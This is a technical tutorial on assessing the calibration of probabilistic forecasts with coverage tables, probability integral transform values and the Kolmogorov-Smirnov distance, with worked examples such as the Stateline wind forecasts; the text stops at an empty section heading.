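# Checking the calibration of probabilistic predictions with coverage tables and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of the probability integral transform

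## Predictive distributions, prediction intervals and the probability integral transform

A probabilistic prediction, or probabilistic forecast, is a whole probability distribution for a quantity not yet observed, whereas a point forecast is a single number. Meteorologists issue probabilistic forecasts for temperature and wind speed, the Bank of England publishes them for inflation, and financial risk managers use them for portfolio values. The forecasts are calibrated if outcomes fall where the distributions put them, with about half below the forecast medians, about nine in ten inside the 90% prediction intervals, and likewise for any other probability. One common check of calibration is a coverage table, which compares the share of outcomes inside prediction intervals with the probability the forecaster gave to those intervals. Another uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which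 turns each outcome into a number between 0 and 1. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance measures how far these PIT values are from an even spread. Coverage can also be calculated from the PIT values.

### Quantiles and central intervals

A predictive distribution is the probability distribution a forecaster gives for one outcome before seeing it. Its cumulative distribution function (CDF), F, gives the forecast probability F(x) that the outcome is at or below x. The inverse of F gives the quantiles. The outcome has forecast probability p of being at or below F⁻¹(p), so F⁻¹(0.5) is the forecast median.

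A central interval leaves equal forecast probability below and above it. If it holds probability λ, called its nominal coverage, its ends are F⁻¹((1−λ)/2) and F⁻¹((1+λ)/2). For λ = 0.90 the ends are the 5% and 95% quantiles. Suppose the forecast for tomorrow's noon temperature is normal with mean 18 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, written N(18, 2²). Its 5% and 95% quantiles lie 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean, so the central 90% interval runs from 14.7 to 21.3 °C. The central 50% interval runs from 16.7 to 19.3 °C.

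Some forecasters instead report highest-density intervals, which contain the most probable values. These match central intervals when the distribution is symmetric with one peak. They differ when it is skewed, and then the simple link between intervals and PIT values described below holds only for central intervals.

### Why one outcome settles nothing

Suppose the temperature turns out to be 25 °C. The forecaster gave a value that high about one chance in 4,300, so the outcome is surprising, but it does not refute the forecast, because a normal density is positive at every temperature. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, make this point about Gaussian processes, models that interpolate an unknown function and attach a normal distribution to each new point. A single outcome can refute a forecast only if it falls in a region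 to which the forecast gave zero probability. No one can compare the forecast with the true distribution for that day either, because the true density "is never observed, even after the fact" (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1998, *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*).

With many outcomes, the forecasts imply frequencies that can be checked. Suppose a forecaster issues 100 forecasts and only 70 of the outcomes, independent of one another, fall inside the central 90% intervals. Under perfect calibration the chance of 70 or fewer is about one in forty million, so either the forecasts are miscalibrated or something very rare has happened. This check assesses the forecasts together and does not single out the forecast for any one day. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, points out that even an ideal forecaster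 will now and then be far off.

### The PIT value and its distribution

Forecasts made on different days, or for different quantities, have different centres and widths, so the raw outcomes cannot go into one pool. The PIT value puts them on a common scale. For a forecast F and an outcome y it is

u = F(y),

the probability the forecaster gave to outcomes at or below the one observed. With the forecast N(18, 2²), an outcome of 21 °C has PIT value 0.933, and an outcome of 25 °C has PIT value 0.9998. An outcome at the forecast median always has PIT value 0.5, whether the unit is degrees or euros.

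If the outcome really does come from F, and F is continuous, the PIT value has the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The proof is short. Let Y be the random outcome, let U = F(Y), and take any p between 0 and 1. When F is strictly increasing, F(Y) ≤ p holds exactly when Y ≤ F⁻¹(p). Therefore

P(U ≤ p) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = F(F⁻¹(p)) = p,

and a variable that falls at or below p with probability p, for every p, is uniform. If F has flat stretches the argument still works, with F⁻¹(p) standing for the largest value at which F is no higher than p. If F has jumps, as it does for counts, the last step fails and the PIT value needs an adjustment.

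The result does not depend on the shape of F, so each case can have its own forecast, and the PIT values from all cases can still be pooled into a single uniform sample if the forecasts are right. The check does not require knowing the true distributions. For forecasts issued one after another, Diebold and colleagues prove that if each forecast is the correct distribution of the next outcome given all the earlier ones, the PIT values are independent as well as uniform. They write the joint density of the outcomes as a product of conditional densities and change variables from outcomes to PIT values. The joint density of the PIT values is then a product of ratios of true density to forecast density, and each ratio equals 1 when the forecast is correct.

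Forecasts are called probabilistically calibrated if their PIT values, taken together, are uniformly distributed. Correct forecasts have this property, but some poor forecasts have it too.

The transform was used to test samples before it was used to judge forecasts. Karl Pearson (1933), in *On a method of determining whether a sample of size n*, used it to test whether a sample came from a known distribution. According to Cousins (2007), in *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values*, Pearson learned only after his paper was typeset that Ronald Fisher had already published the method in a 1932 edition of a textbook. Pearson's son Egon, in *The probability integral transformation for testing goodness of fit* (1938), considered hypothesised distributions with the wrong mean, standard deviation or shape. Most authors cite Murray Rosenblatt's *Remarks on a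 Multivariate Transformation* (1952), which turns several dependent variables into independent uniform ones by taking the CDF of each given those before it. Rosenblatt also suggests a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the result. In 1984 Philip Dawid proposed using PIT values to judge forecasters, along with the principle, restated in his *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, that the assessment should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes observed. Diebold and colleagues introduced the method to econometrics in 1998 and tried it on daily S&P 500 returns.

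### How coverage follows from PIT values

Because F is increasing, y ≤ F⁻¹(p) exactly when u ≤ p. The same holds at the lower end of an interval, so

F⁻¹(0.05) ≤ y ≤ F⁻¹(0.95) exactly when 0.05 ≤ u ≤ 0.95.

An outcome is inside the central 90% interval if and only if its PIT value u is between 0.05 and 0.95. The 21 °C outcome (u = 0.933) is inside, and the 25 °C outcome is outside. For a central interval at level λ, the bounds on u are (1−λ)/2 and (1+λ)/2.

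Both checks therefore use the same PIT values, and anyone who has stored them can count coverage at any level without going back to the forecasts. The folded PIT, |2u − 1|, is 0 for an outcome at the forecast median and close to 1 for an outcome in either tail. The outcome lies in the central interval of level λ exactly when |2u − 1| ≤ λ, so empirical coverage at level λ is the share of folded PIT values no greater than λ. Valentin uses this identity to check a whole curve of coverage levels with one test.

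Coverage can also be read from a histogram of the PIT values. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, use 20 bins, so that the 10 central bins hold the outcomes inside the 50% intervals and the 18 central bins hold those inside the 90% intervals. They therefore call a separate list of coverage figures redundant. The bounds of the 95% interval, 0.025 and 0.975, fall in the middle of the outermost bins, so checking its coverage requires 40 bins or the PIT values themselves.

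### The shapes of a PIT histogram

Correct forecasts give a flat histogram, apart from chance variation. Diebold and colleagues derive that if the true density is g and the forecast density is f, the density of the PIT values at u is g(x)/f(x), where x = F⁻¹(u). The histogram therefore rises above the flat line where the forecaster gave outcomes too little probability and falls below it where the forecaster gave them too much.

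Forecasts that are too narrow give the tails too little probability, so PIT values pile up near 0 and 1 and the histogram is U-shaped. Forecasts that are too wide produce a histogram with a hump in the middle. Biased forecasts produce a sloped histogram. If they run too high, outcomes tend to land low in the forecast distributions, so PIT values crowd towards 0 and the histogram slopes down from left to right.

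A simulation in scores' *The Probability Integral Transform (PIT)*, the tutorial of a Python package for checking forecasts, shows all of these. In each of 10,000 cases the program draws a mean μ from N(0, 1) and then an outcome from N(μ, 1). One forecaster issues the true distribution, and others shift it by 0.3 or stretch or shrink its standard deviation by a factor of 1.3. The tutorial also uses two numerical summaries, the mean of the PIT values, which is 1/2 for a uniform distribution, and their variance, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. For these forecasters the long-run values follow from the normal distribution:

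| Forecast (truth is N(μ, 1)) | Histogram | Mean of PIT | Variance of PIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(μ, 1), correct | flat | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| N(μ + 0.3, 1), too high | slopes down | 0.42 | 0.080 |
| N(μ − 0.3, 1), too low | slopes up | 0.58 | 0.080 |
| N(μ, 1.3²), too wide | hump | 0.50 | 0.061 |
| N(μ, (1/1.3)²), too narrow | U | 0.50 | 0.108 |

Even the correct forecaster's histogram was not flat. With 10,000 outcomes, its 20 bins each held between 4.7% and 5.4% of the PIT values, against an expected 5%. With 100 outcomes, the expected count is only five per bin, so the bars will look uneven however good the forecasts are. Gneiting and colleagues find 10 or 20 bins generally adequate. For small samples, they consider a plot of the empirical CDF of the PIT values against the diagonal good enough to show large departures from uniformity.

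These shapes can mislead. Gneiting and colleagues write that a U shape "often" means forecasts that are too narrow, but one of their examples produces a U in another way. Their mean-biased forecaster issues a normal distribution of exactly the right width, centred one standard deviation too high or too low with equal probability each time. By the density-ratio formula, this forecaster's PIT density is 0.61 in the middle and 1.63 at u = 0.05 and u = 0.95, which is a clear U although no single forecast is too narrow. Errors can also combine. Diebold and colleagues issued N(0, 1) forecasts for 4,000 simulated returns with heavy tails and changing volatility, and got a "butterfly": a bump in the middle with a wing at each end, because too many outcomes were very close to the centre and too many were very far from it. They prefer histograms to a bare KS test because a rejection by the test does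 not reveal what is wrong.

Gneiting and colleagues use "calibration" to mean the statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes, which makes it a joint property of the two. Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are, which depends only on the forecasts.

### An example with the wrong width

In an artificial example where the true distribution is known, we can calculate the exact result each check should give. Suppose the forecaster issues N(0, 1) every time, and the outcomes are drawn independently from N(0, 1.2²). Valentin uses a similar set-up, with outcomes from N(0, (1 + ε)²), to study how tests respond to a slight misstatement of width; here ε is 0.2. The forecast has the right centre and bell shape, but its standard deviation is only 83% of the true one.

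The forecaster cannot detect this from a single outcome. An outcome of 1.8 has PIT value 0.964 and lies outside the forecaster's central 90% interval (−1.645 to 1.645) but inside the true one (−1.97 to 1.97). The forecaster learns only that one outcome landed in the outer tenth of the predicted distribution, which should happen for one outcome in ten if the forecasts are calibrated.

Over many outcomes the density-ratio formula gives the shape of the histogram. With x = F⁻¹(u), the PIT density is

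(1/1.2) · exp(0.153 x²),

which is 0.83 at u = 0.5, 1.26 at u = 0.05 and u = 0.95, and 1.9 at u = 0.01 and u = 0.99. It is below 1 for PIT values between about 0.14 and 0.86 and above 1 outside that range. The histogram is a shallow U, with its excess concentrated at the extreme ends.

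## Building and reading a coverage table

A coverage table has one row for each nominal level. Each row gives the share of outcomes inside the intervals, the chance variation expected in that share, and the average width of the intervals. When the predictive distributions are too narrow, the shares fall below the nominal levels. The analyst has to judge whether a shortfall is larger than chance variation would explain.

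### The procedure

1. Choose the nominal levels before looking at the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues report 50% and 90%, while Valentin uses ten levels, from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points. A low level checks the middle of the distributions and a high level checks the tails, so a table needs at least one of each.
2. For every forecast and every level λ, compute the two forecast quantiles at which the central interval ends. The outcome must have had no influence on the forecast.
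3. At each level, count the outcomes below the interval, inside it and above it, and divide by the number of outcomes n. Stored PIT values give the same counts.
4. Beside the share inside, write its binomial standard error, √(p(1−p)/n).
5. Average the widths of the intervals at each level.

The standard error comes from treating each outcome as an independent trial with probability p of landing inside. The number inside then has a binomial distribution with variance np(1−p), so the share inside has standard deviation √(p(1−p)/n). For 100 outcomes and p = 0.90, this is 3.0 percentage points. When judging whether a gap could be chance, p should be the nominal coverage, because the standard error should then measure how much the share would vary if the forecasts were calibrated. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017), a guide to simulation methods, puts the observed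 share in the formula instead, which suits its purpose of attaching an uncertainty to an estimate. The choice matters little in large samples unless the share is close to 0 or 1. If all 100 outcomes land inside, for example, using the observed share gives a standard error of zero.

Two standard errors either side of the nominal level is a good range for observed coverage near 50% but a rough one near 100%, where the binomial distribution is skewed. Valentin uses exact binomial limits and rejects a level if the number of covered outcomes falls below the 2.5% quantile or above the 97.5% quantile. With 100 outcomes at nominal 90%, the accepted counts run from 84 to 95. These limits assume independent outcomes, and dependence between forecasts usually makes the true variation larger.

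Financial risk managers have their own version, Paul Kupiec's likelihood-ratio test of 1995, for which *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the formula. Let p now be the promised miss rate, T₁ the number of misses, T₀ the number of hits, and π = T₁/(T₀ + T₁) the observed miss rate. The statistic is

LR = 2 [T₁ ln(π/p) + T₀ ln((1−π)/(1−p))],

which in large samples follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom if the promised rate is right. For 17 misses in 100 at a promised 10%, LR is 4.60 and the p-value 0.032. Doubling the exact binomial tail probability gives 0.041, so the two versions agree well enough here.

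Combining different kinds of outcomes in one row of a coverage table can hide large errors. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) computes coverage for forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in four European countries, with 128 outcomes of each kind for the baseline model. For cases, that model's 50% intervals contained 38% of outcomes and its 90% intervals contained 73%. For deaths, they contained 64% and 99%. The model was overconfident about cases and too cautious about deaths, but a single row for both would show 51% coverage for the 50% intervals, very close to the nominal level.

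### Central, one-sided and highest-density intervals

If a continuous forecast is right, any interval to which it gives probability λ will contain the outcome with probability λ. All three types of interval can therefore be used in a coverage table. They differ in how easily an analyst can compute them, score them and learn from their misses.

Highest-density intervals are appealing because, for a distribution with one peak, they are the shortest intervals with a given probability. For example, if a waiting time has an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, the shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 2.30 hours. The central one runs from 0.05 to 3.00 hours and is 28% longer. Valentin prefers central intervals partly because they are "more conservative" for skewed distributions. They are longer, but both types hold the same forecast probability, so if the forecast is correct, they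 cover the outcome equally often.

The theory of scoring gives a better reason to use central intervals. A scoring rule is a penalty computed from the forecast and the outcome. It encourages honest reporting of a type of interval if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the interval of that type that they believe in. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) proves that such rules exist for central intervals and that none exists for shortest intervals over broad classes of distributions. It leaves the question open for some important classes, including mixtures of normal distributions. Central intervals are also preserved under a change of scale. For example, taking logarithms of the endpoints of the central interval for wind speed gives the central interval for the logarithm of wind speed, but this does not hold in general for shortest intervals. Finally,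 only central intervals have the simple link to the folded PIT.

A one-sided interval runs from minus infinity up to a forecast quantile, or from a quantile upwards. It suits users who care about only one side, such as a bank that has to hold capital against large losses. *Forecasting With Factor-Augmented Quantile Autoregressions* (2020) points out that a forecast of a single quantile is in effect a one-sided interval, so its coverage can be checked with the same count. For example, a tenth of outcomes should fall below the 10% quantile. Bosse and colleagues' software plots this "quantile coverage" next to the coverage of central intervals.

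### Misses below and above

The coverage of a central interval combines the errors at its two ends, so it can hide a bias. Suppose outcomes come from N(0, 1) and the forecaster always issues N(0.5, 1.118²), which is half a standard deviation too high and 12% too wide. The central 90% interval runs from −1.34 to 2.34 and contains 90.0% of outcomes, as it should, because the extra width offsets the bias. But 9.0% of outcomes fall below the interval and 1.0% above it, where a calibrated forecast would have 5% on each side.

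Without the surplus width, the same bias would reduce coverage to 85.8%. An analyst who looked only at that figure might think the intervals were too narrow and widen them, when they should be shifted instead. Counting the misses on each side separately prevents this mistake. Even a small sample can show the direction of the bias. If misses were equally likely on either side, ten misses would split nine to one or more unevenly only 2% of the time.

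### What the width column adds

A forecaster can raise coverage by widening the intervals, so coverage should be read together with width. The interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, combines the two in one number. For a central interval from a to b with nominal coverage 1 − α, the penalty is the width b − a plus, if the outcome falls outside the interval, 2/α times the distance by which it misses. For a 90% interval, this multiplier is 20. Brehmer and Gneiting show that, up to rescaling, this is the only suitable score for central intervals that treats both sides alike and does not depend on where the scale's zero is.

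The forecaster who issues N(0, 1) when outcomes come from N(0, 1.2²) gives 90% intervals that are 3.29 wide, while correct ones would be 3.95 wide. The average penalty for misses is 1.88 for the narrow interval and 1.00 for the correct one. Adding width and penalty gives expected interval scores of 5.17 and 4.95, so the narrow interval does worse, since lower scores are better. The score also reflects how far outside the interval the misses fall, which a count of misses ignores. *Forecasting With Factor-Augmented Quantile Autoregressions* reports the interval score alongside coverage because its forecasting period is so short that coverage rates alone might not separate the methods.

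### The example with 100 and 500 outcomes

If this same forecaster's interval extends z forecast standard deviations on each side of its center, the long-run share of outcomes inside it is 2Φ(z/1.2) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal CDF. For the 90% interval, z = 1.645 and the share is 83.0%. The table also gives the standard error of each share under perfect calibration, and the chance that a two-sided 5% binomial test at that coverage level alone would reject the forecasts.

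| Nominal coverage | True coverage | Gap (points) | Standard error, n = 100 | Chance of rejection, n = 100 | Standard error, n = 500 | Chance of rejection, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.6% | −7.4 | 5.0 | 27% | 2.2 | 91% |
| 80% | 71.4% | −8.6 | 4.0 | 50% | 1.8 | 99% |
| 90% | 83.0% | −7.0 | 3.0 | 55% | 1.3 | over 99% |
| 95% | 89.8% | −5.2 | 2.2 | 45% | 1.0 | 99% |

With 100 outcomes, a forecaster whose standard deviation is a sixth too small has a roughly even chance of passing at each of the 80%, 90% and 95% levels, and will usually pass at 50%. In about one sample in thirty, 90 or more of the 100 outcomes would fall inside the 90% intervals. With 500 outcomes, the error is easy to detect at any level.

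The size of the gap in points is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence of miscalibration. The gap is smallest at the 95% level, yet with 500 outcomes it is 5.4 standard errors there and only 3.3 at the 50% level, because a share near 100% varies less by chance. The misses also show the discrepancy at 95%, since the forecaster expects 5% of outcomes to fall outside those intervals and 10.2% do.

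Valentin argues that in safety-critical work only intervals that are too narrow are dangerous, and puts the test's whole 5% error rate in the lower tail. For this forecaster, with 100 outcomes at nominal 90%, that raises the chance of rejection from 55% to about 65%, but the test can then never reject intervals that are too wide.

### How many outcomes a given precision takes

A standard error of SE requires n = p(1−p)/SE² outcomes. At nominal 95%, 1,000 outcomes give a standard error of 0.69 percentage points. Reducing it to half a point takes 1,900 outcomes, and a quarter of a point takes 7,600, because halving the standard error quadruples the number required. That number is largest at nominal 50%, where a standard error of half a point takes 10,000 outcomes. *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026), which reports coverage from 1,000 simulated data sets per setting, therefore advises caution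 about differences of roughly one point from nominal.

To plan a coverage check, an analyst needs to know the size of error it should detect as well as the standard error. A two-sided 5% test of nominal 90% coverage needs about 165 outcomes to have an 80% chance of rejecting if true coverage is 83%, and about 1,900 if true coverage is 88%. A table built from 200 outcomes can therefore reveal a badly calibrated forecaster, but it cannot show that a forecaster's coverage is within two points of nominal.

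Few researchers do this calculation. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* reviews the simulation studies in one volume of a medical statistics journal. Of the 87 studies that stated how many data sets they simulated, four gave a reason for the number, and the most common choices were 500 and 1,000. The number of data sets determines the precision of a coverage estimate only if each data set supplies one independent outcome. Test points from the same data set share its errors, so they provide less information than the same number of independent outcomes.

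### Several levels in one table

The rows of a coverage table are tempting to read as separate pieces of evidence. They are not, because each row counts the same outcomes. Every outcome inside a 50% central interval is also inside the 80%, 90% and 95% intervals from the same forecast. Between the 90% and 95% rows, only the outcomes with folded PIT between 0.90 and 0.95 change places. For independent outcomes and perfect calibration, the correlation between the shares at levels s and t, with s below t, is

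√( s(1−t) / (t(1−s)) ).

The correlation between the observed coverages in two rows is 0.69 for the 90% and 95% intervals, and 0.23 for the 50% and 95% intervals. If the 90% row is two standard errors low by chance, the 95% row will on average be 1.4 standard errors low. Two neighbouring rows that both fall short are therefore only slightly stronger evidence of miscalibration than one.

More rows also make a false alarm more likely. If an analyst tested ten levels at 5% each and the tests were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would fail at least one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40%. The overlap between rows lowers this figure, but Valentin notes that it stays far above 5%. So in a table of ten rows, one row that is two standard errors from its nominal level is weak evidence of miscalibration, and requiring every row to pass will reject many good forecasters.

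The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests, so ten levels with an overall rate of 5% are each tested at 0.5%. This keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5% however the rows depend on each other. Coverage counts never have the worst possible dependence, which the correction allows for, so it loses more power than necessary. With 100 outcomes at nominal 90%, the uncorrected test rejects when 83 or fewer fall inside, and the corrected test only when 80 or fewer do. In the example above, the chance of catching the narrow forecaster at that level drops from 55% to 25%. Sture Holm's step-down variant recovers a little of the lost power.

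Analysts can avoid much of the loss. Those who care mainly about one level can name it in advance, test only that one, and treat the other rows as description. Others can test all the levels at once. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (2017) covers several such joint tests, including a Pearson chi-squared test, which sorts the outcomes into non-overlapping bands so that each outcome counts once. With levels 50, 80, 90 and 95%, the first band is the 50% interval, the second is the part of the 80% interval outside the 50% interval, and so on, with the fifth band covering everything outside the 95% interval. The five bands should hold 50, 30, 10, 5 and 5% of outcomes for a calibrated forecaster, but they hold 42.6, 28.9, 11.5, 6.8 and 10.2% for the narrow forecaster.

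The statistic sums, over the bands, the squared difference between observed and expected counts divided by the expected count. For 500 outcomes in exactly these proportions it is 37.6, against a 5% cutoff of 9.5. Most of it comes from the outermost band, so the calculation also shows where the error is. Another option is a joint band around the whole coverage curve, which uses the exact correlation between levels and doesn't require choosing bands.

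### The Stateline wind forecasts

Gneiting and colleagues compare three methods of forecasting the hourly average wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind energy centre, on the border of Oregon and Washington. They evaluate 5,136 forecasts per method from May to November 2003. The persistence method centres its forecast on the latest wind speed and bases the spread on the 19 most recent errors of that rule. The autoregressive method removes the daily cycle, fits a time-series model to the last 40 days and issues a normal distribution, with any probability of negative wind speeds moved to zero. The regime-switching method adds readings from two nearby weather towers, identifies the current weather regime and uses a separate model for each regime.

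The last column below is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which integrates the squared difference between the forecast CDF and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome. Lower is better, and the score has the same units as the forecast. It is a proper score, meaning its expected value is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution.

| Method | Inside 50% intervals | Inside 90% intervals | Mean width, 50% (m/s) | Mean width, 90% (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) |
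|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% | 89.2% | 2.63 | 7.51 | 1.20 |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% | 90.4% | 2.74 | 6.55 | 1.12 |
| Regime-switching | 51.2% | 88.4% | 2.20 | 5.31 | 0.97 |

With 5,136 outcomes, the binomial standard error is 0.70 points at the 50% level and 0.42 at the 90% level. A reader who saw only the 90% column would pick the autoregressive method as the best calibrated, since its coverage there is 0.4 points from nominal, or about one standard error. But its coverage at the 50% level is 5.6 points too high, which is eight standard errors. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) warns that good coverage at a single level does not rule out miscalibration elsewhere in the distribution.

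The autoregressive forecasts put 40% of their probability outside the 50% interval but inside the 90% interval, and only 34.8% of outcomes landed there. Gneiting and colleagues attribute the miscalibration to the method's variance, which changes only as the training window slides forward and so doesn't reflect quick changes in how predictable the wind is. Intervals that are too wide in steady hours and too narrow in unsettled ones would produce too many outcomes inside the 50% interval and about the right number outside the 90% interval.

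The regime-switching method has the opposite problem. Its 50% coverage is fine, at 1.7 standard errors above nominal, but its 90% coverage is 1.6 points low, which is 3.8 standard errors. These standard errors assume independent outcomes, but hourly forecasts made two hours ahead overlap. For ideal forecasts, the resulting dependence reaches only one hour back and can raise the standard error by a factor of at most √2. With that larger standard error, the 90% coverage is still 2.7 standard errors low, so the 90% intervals are probably a little too narrow.

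The shortfall is real but small compared with the difference in width. The regime-switching 90% intervals are on average 19% shorter than the autoregressive ones and 29% shorter than the persistence ones. If forecast errors were roughly normal, widening the regime-switching intervals by about 5% would bring their coverage up to 90% and still leave them 15% shorter than the autoregressive ones. Average widths can mislead when widths vary from hour to hour, as they do most for persistence, so Gneiting and colleagues also draw box plots of the widths.

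Persistence has the coverage closest to nominal over the two levels, but the worst score of the three methods. Its 90% intervals are 7.5 m/s wide, too wide to be of much use. Gneiting and colleagues rank the regime-switching method first, and its CRPS was lower than the autoregressive method's in each of the seven months. If the two methods were equally good and the months were independent, that would happen with probability 1/128.

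## Computing the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of the PIT values

A coverage table checks forecasts only at the levels someone chose for its rows. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance uses every PIT value and needs no choice of levels. Let Ĝ(u) be the share of PIT values at or below u, which is their empirical CDF. For calibrated forecasts this share should be close to u itself. The KS distance is the largest gap between the two, whatever its sign:

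D = max |Ĝ(u) − u|, over all u from 0 to 1.

A distance of 0.10 means that for some probability u, the share of outcomes at or below the forecast u-quantiles differed from u by ten percentage points.

### The calculation by hand

The empirical CDF rises by 1/n at each PIT value and stays flat until the next, while the diagonal it should follow rises steadily. The gap between them changes at a constant rate along each flat stretch, so its size is largest at one end. It is therefore enough to check the gap just before and just after each step, as the MIT course notes *Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon Tests* (2015) explain.

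1. Sort the n PIT values from smallest to largest and call them u(1), …, u(n).
2. For each i, compute i/n − u(i), the height of the staircase above the diagonal just after the step.
3. For each i, compute u(i) − (i−1)/n, its depth below the diagonal just before the step.
4. Take the largest of these 2n numbers.

Here is the calculation for ten PIT values.

| i | u(i) | i/10 − u(i) | u(i) − (i−1)/10 |
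|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.83 | −0.03 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 0.94 | −0.04 | **0.14** |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The KS distance is 0.14. It occurs just below 0.94, where eight of the ten PIT values (80%) lie to the left, compared with the 94% expected under calibration.

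Two programming shortcuts underestimate the distance here. Code that compares u(i) only with i/n finds a largest gap of 0.13, because it omits the comparison with (i − 1)/n, the value of the empirical distribution function just before it steps up at u(i). Code that evaluates the gap on a grid of tenths finds 0.10. The error can be up to 1/n for the first shortcut and up to the grid spacing for the second, and it makes the forecasts look better calibrated than they are.

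The signs of the gaps also help identify the kind of miscalibration. In this sample the staircase is above the diagonal at low values and below it at high values, so too many outcomes fall in both tails, as would happen if the forecasts were too narrow. If the forecasts were only shifted too high or too low, the gaps would all have the same sign.

Coverage can be computed from the same ten PIT values. The central 50% interval corresponds to PIT values between 0.25 and 0.75, and four of the ten are in that range (0.31, 0.44, 0.52 and 0.66). The central 80% interval corresponds to values between 0.10 and 0.90, which adds 0.17 and 0.83, so it covers six of the ten. The coverages of 40% and 60% are below the nominal 50% and 80%, but a calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals would cover six or fewer of ten outcomes 12% of the time.

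### How large the distance is by chance

The KS distance D is above zero even for calibrated forecasts. With n PIT values, it is at least 1/(2n). For ten values this minimum is 0.05, reached by the evenly spaced sample 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95. Real samples are much less even, so D is usually larger. To find its typical size, one can repeatedly draw n independent uniform numbers and calculate D. The results approximate the null distribution of D, which is its distribution when the forecasts are calibrated and the outcomes independent. This distribution depends only on n, because calibrated forecasts of any continuous shape have uniform PIT values.

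Andrey Kolmogorov found the large-sample form of this distribution in 1933. As n grows, the chance that √n·D exceeds z approaches

2(e^(−2z²) − e^(−8z²) + e^(−18z²) − …).

Near the 5% point only the first term matters. Setting 2e^(−2z²) equal to 0.05 gives z = √(ln 40 / 2) = 1.358, and hence the usual KS cutoff of about 1.36/√n. For a 1% test the cutoff is 1.63/√n. In 1990 Pascal Massart proved that the first term alone is an upper bound at every sample size, so the 1.36/√n rule never rejects calibrated forecasts more than 5% of the time if the outcomes are independent. This cutoff is slightly too high in small samples, and MIT's notes give a better one, fitted as 1.358/√n − 0.144/n. It lowers the cutoff from 0.248 to 0.243 at n = 30, and from 0.136 to 0.134 at n = 100.

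Exact probabilities for the two-sided distance were hard to compute for a long time. In *Evaluating Kolmogorov's Distribution*, Marsaglia, Tsang and Wang (2003) attribute the popularity of Nikolai Smirnov's one-sided statistics, which use only one of the two gap columns above and have a simpler distribution, to this difficulty. Their program computes the two-sided probabilities to at least 13 digits. Its method gives a probability of 0.026 that a calibrated sample of ten values has a distance of 0.14 or less. The hand-worked sample is therefore more even than about 97% of calibrated samples of its size, despite having few values in the middle. An unusually small distance is no reason to reject a forecaster, although it can be a sign that the outcomes influenced the forecasts.

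Marsaglia and colleagues also give the mean and standard deviation of D for calibrated forecasts, roughly 0.87/√n and 0.26/√n. The table lists the mean next to the cutoff. Its last column is twice the cutoff, the largest error in central interval coverage that a sample could have and still pass.

| Number of outcomes | Mean distance if calibrated | KS cutoff | Largest coverage error in a passing sample (points) |
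|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.123 | 0.192 | 38 |
| 100 | 0.087 | 0.136 | 27 |
| 500 | 0.039 | 0.061 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.043 | 9 |
| 5,000 | 0.012 | 0.019 | 4 |

A distance of 0.09 from 100 outcomes is about what a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets, so it is no evidence of miscalibration. Simard and L'Ecuyer (2011), in *Computing the Two-Sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distribution*, calculate that 41% of calibrated samples of 100 have a distance above 0.087, and that about 98% have a distance between half and twice 0.087. From 1,000 outcomes, a distance of 0.09 is more than double the cutoff, and a calibrated forecaster would get one that large in fewer than one in a million samples. A KS distance cannot be interpreted without its sample size, and ranking methods by distances from test sets of different sizes favours the method with the larger test set.

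Ranking methods by D needs care even when the sample sizes are equal. At n = 100, D has a standard deviation of 0.026 for a calibrated forecaster, so distances of 0.07 for one method and 0.09 for another do not show that the first is better calibrated.

The p-value that software prints is usually accurate enough. Simard and L'Ecuyer found that the version of R current in 2010 used the large-sample formula by default for more than 100 observations. In one case with n = 120, it returned 0.318 when the correct value was 0.300. An error of that size would rarely change a decision.

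A real fault can produce a small distance. For example, a forecaster may issue N(0, 1) while outcomes come from N(0, 1.2²). The long-run share of PIT values at or below u is then Φ(x/1.2), where x is the standard normal quantile of u. The gap Φ(x/1.2) − Φ(x) is largest in absolute value where the forecast and true densities cross, at x = ±1.09 (u = 0.137 and u = 0.863), and its size there is 0.044. Pion and Vazquez prove that the sample distance converges to this long-run distance as the number of independent test points grows, so it will not shrink to zero with more data. But with 100 outcomes, the long-run distance is only half of what chance alone typically produces. The cutoff falls to 0.044 at about 950 outcomes, where the test rejects this forecaster a little more than half the time.

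### How far off the coverage can be

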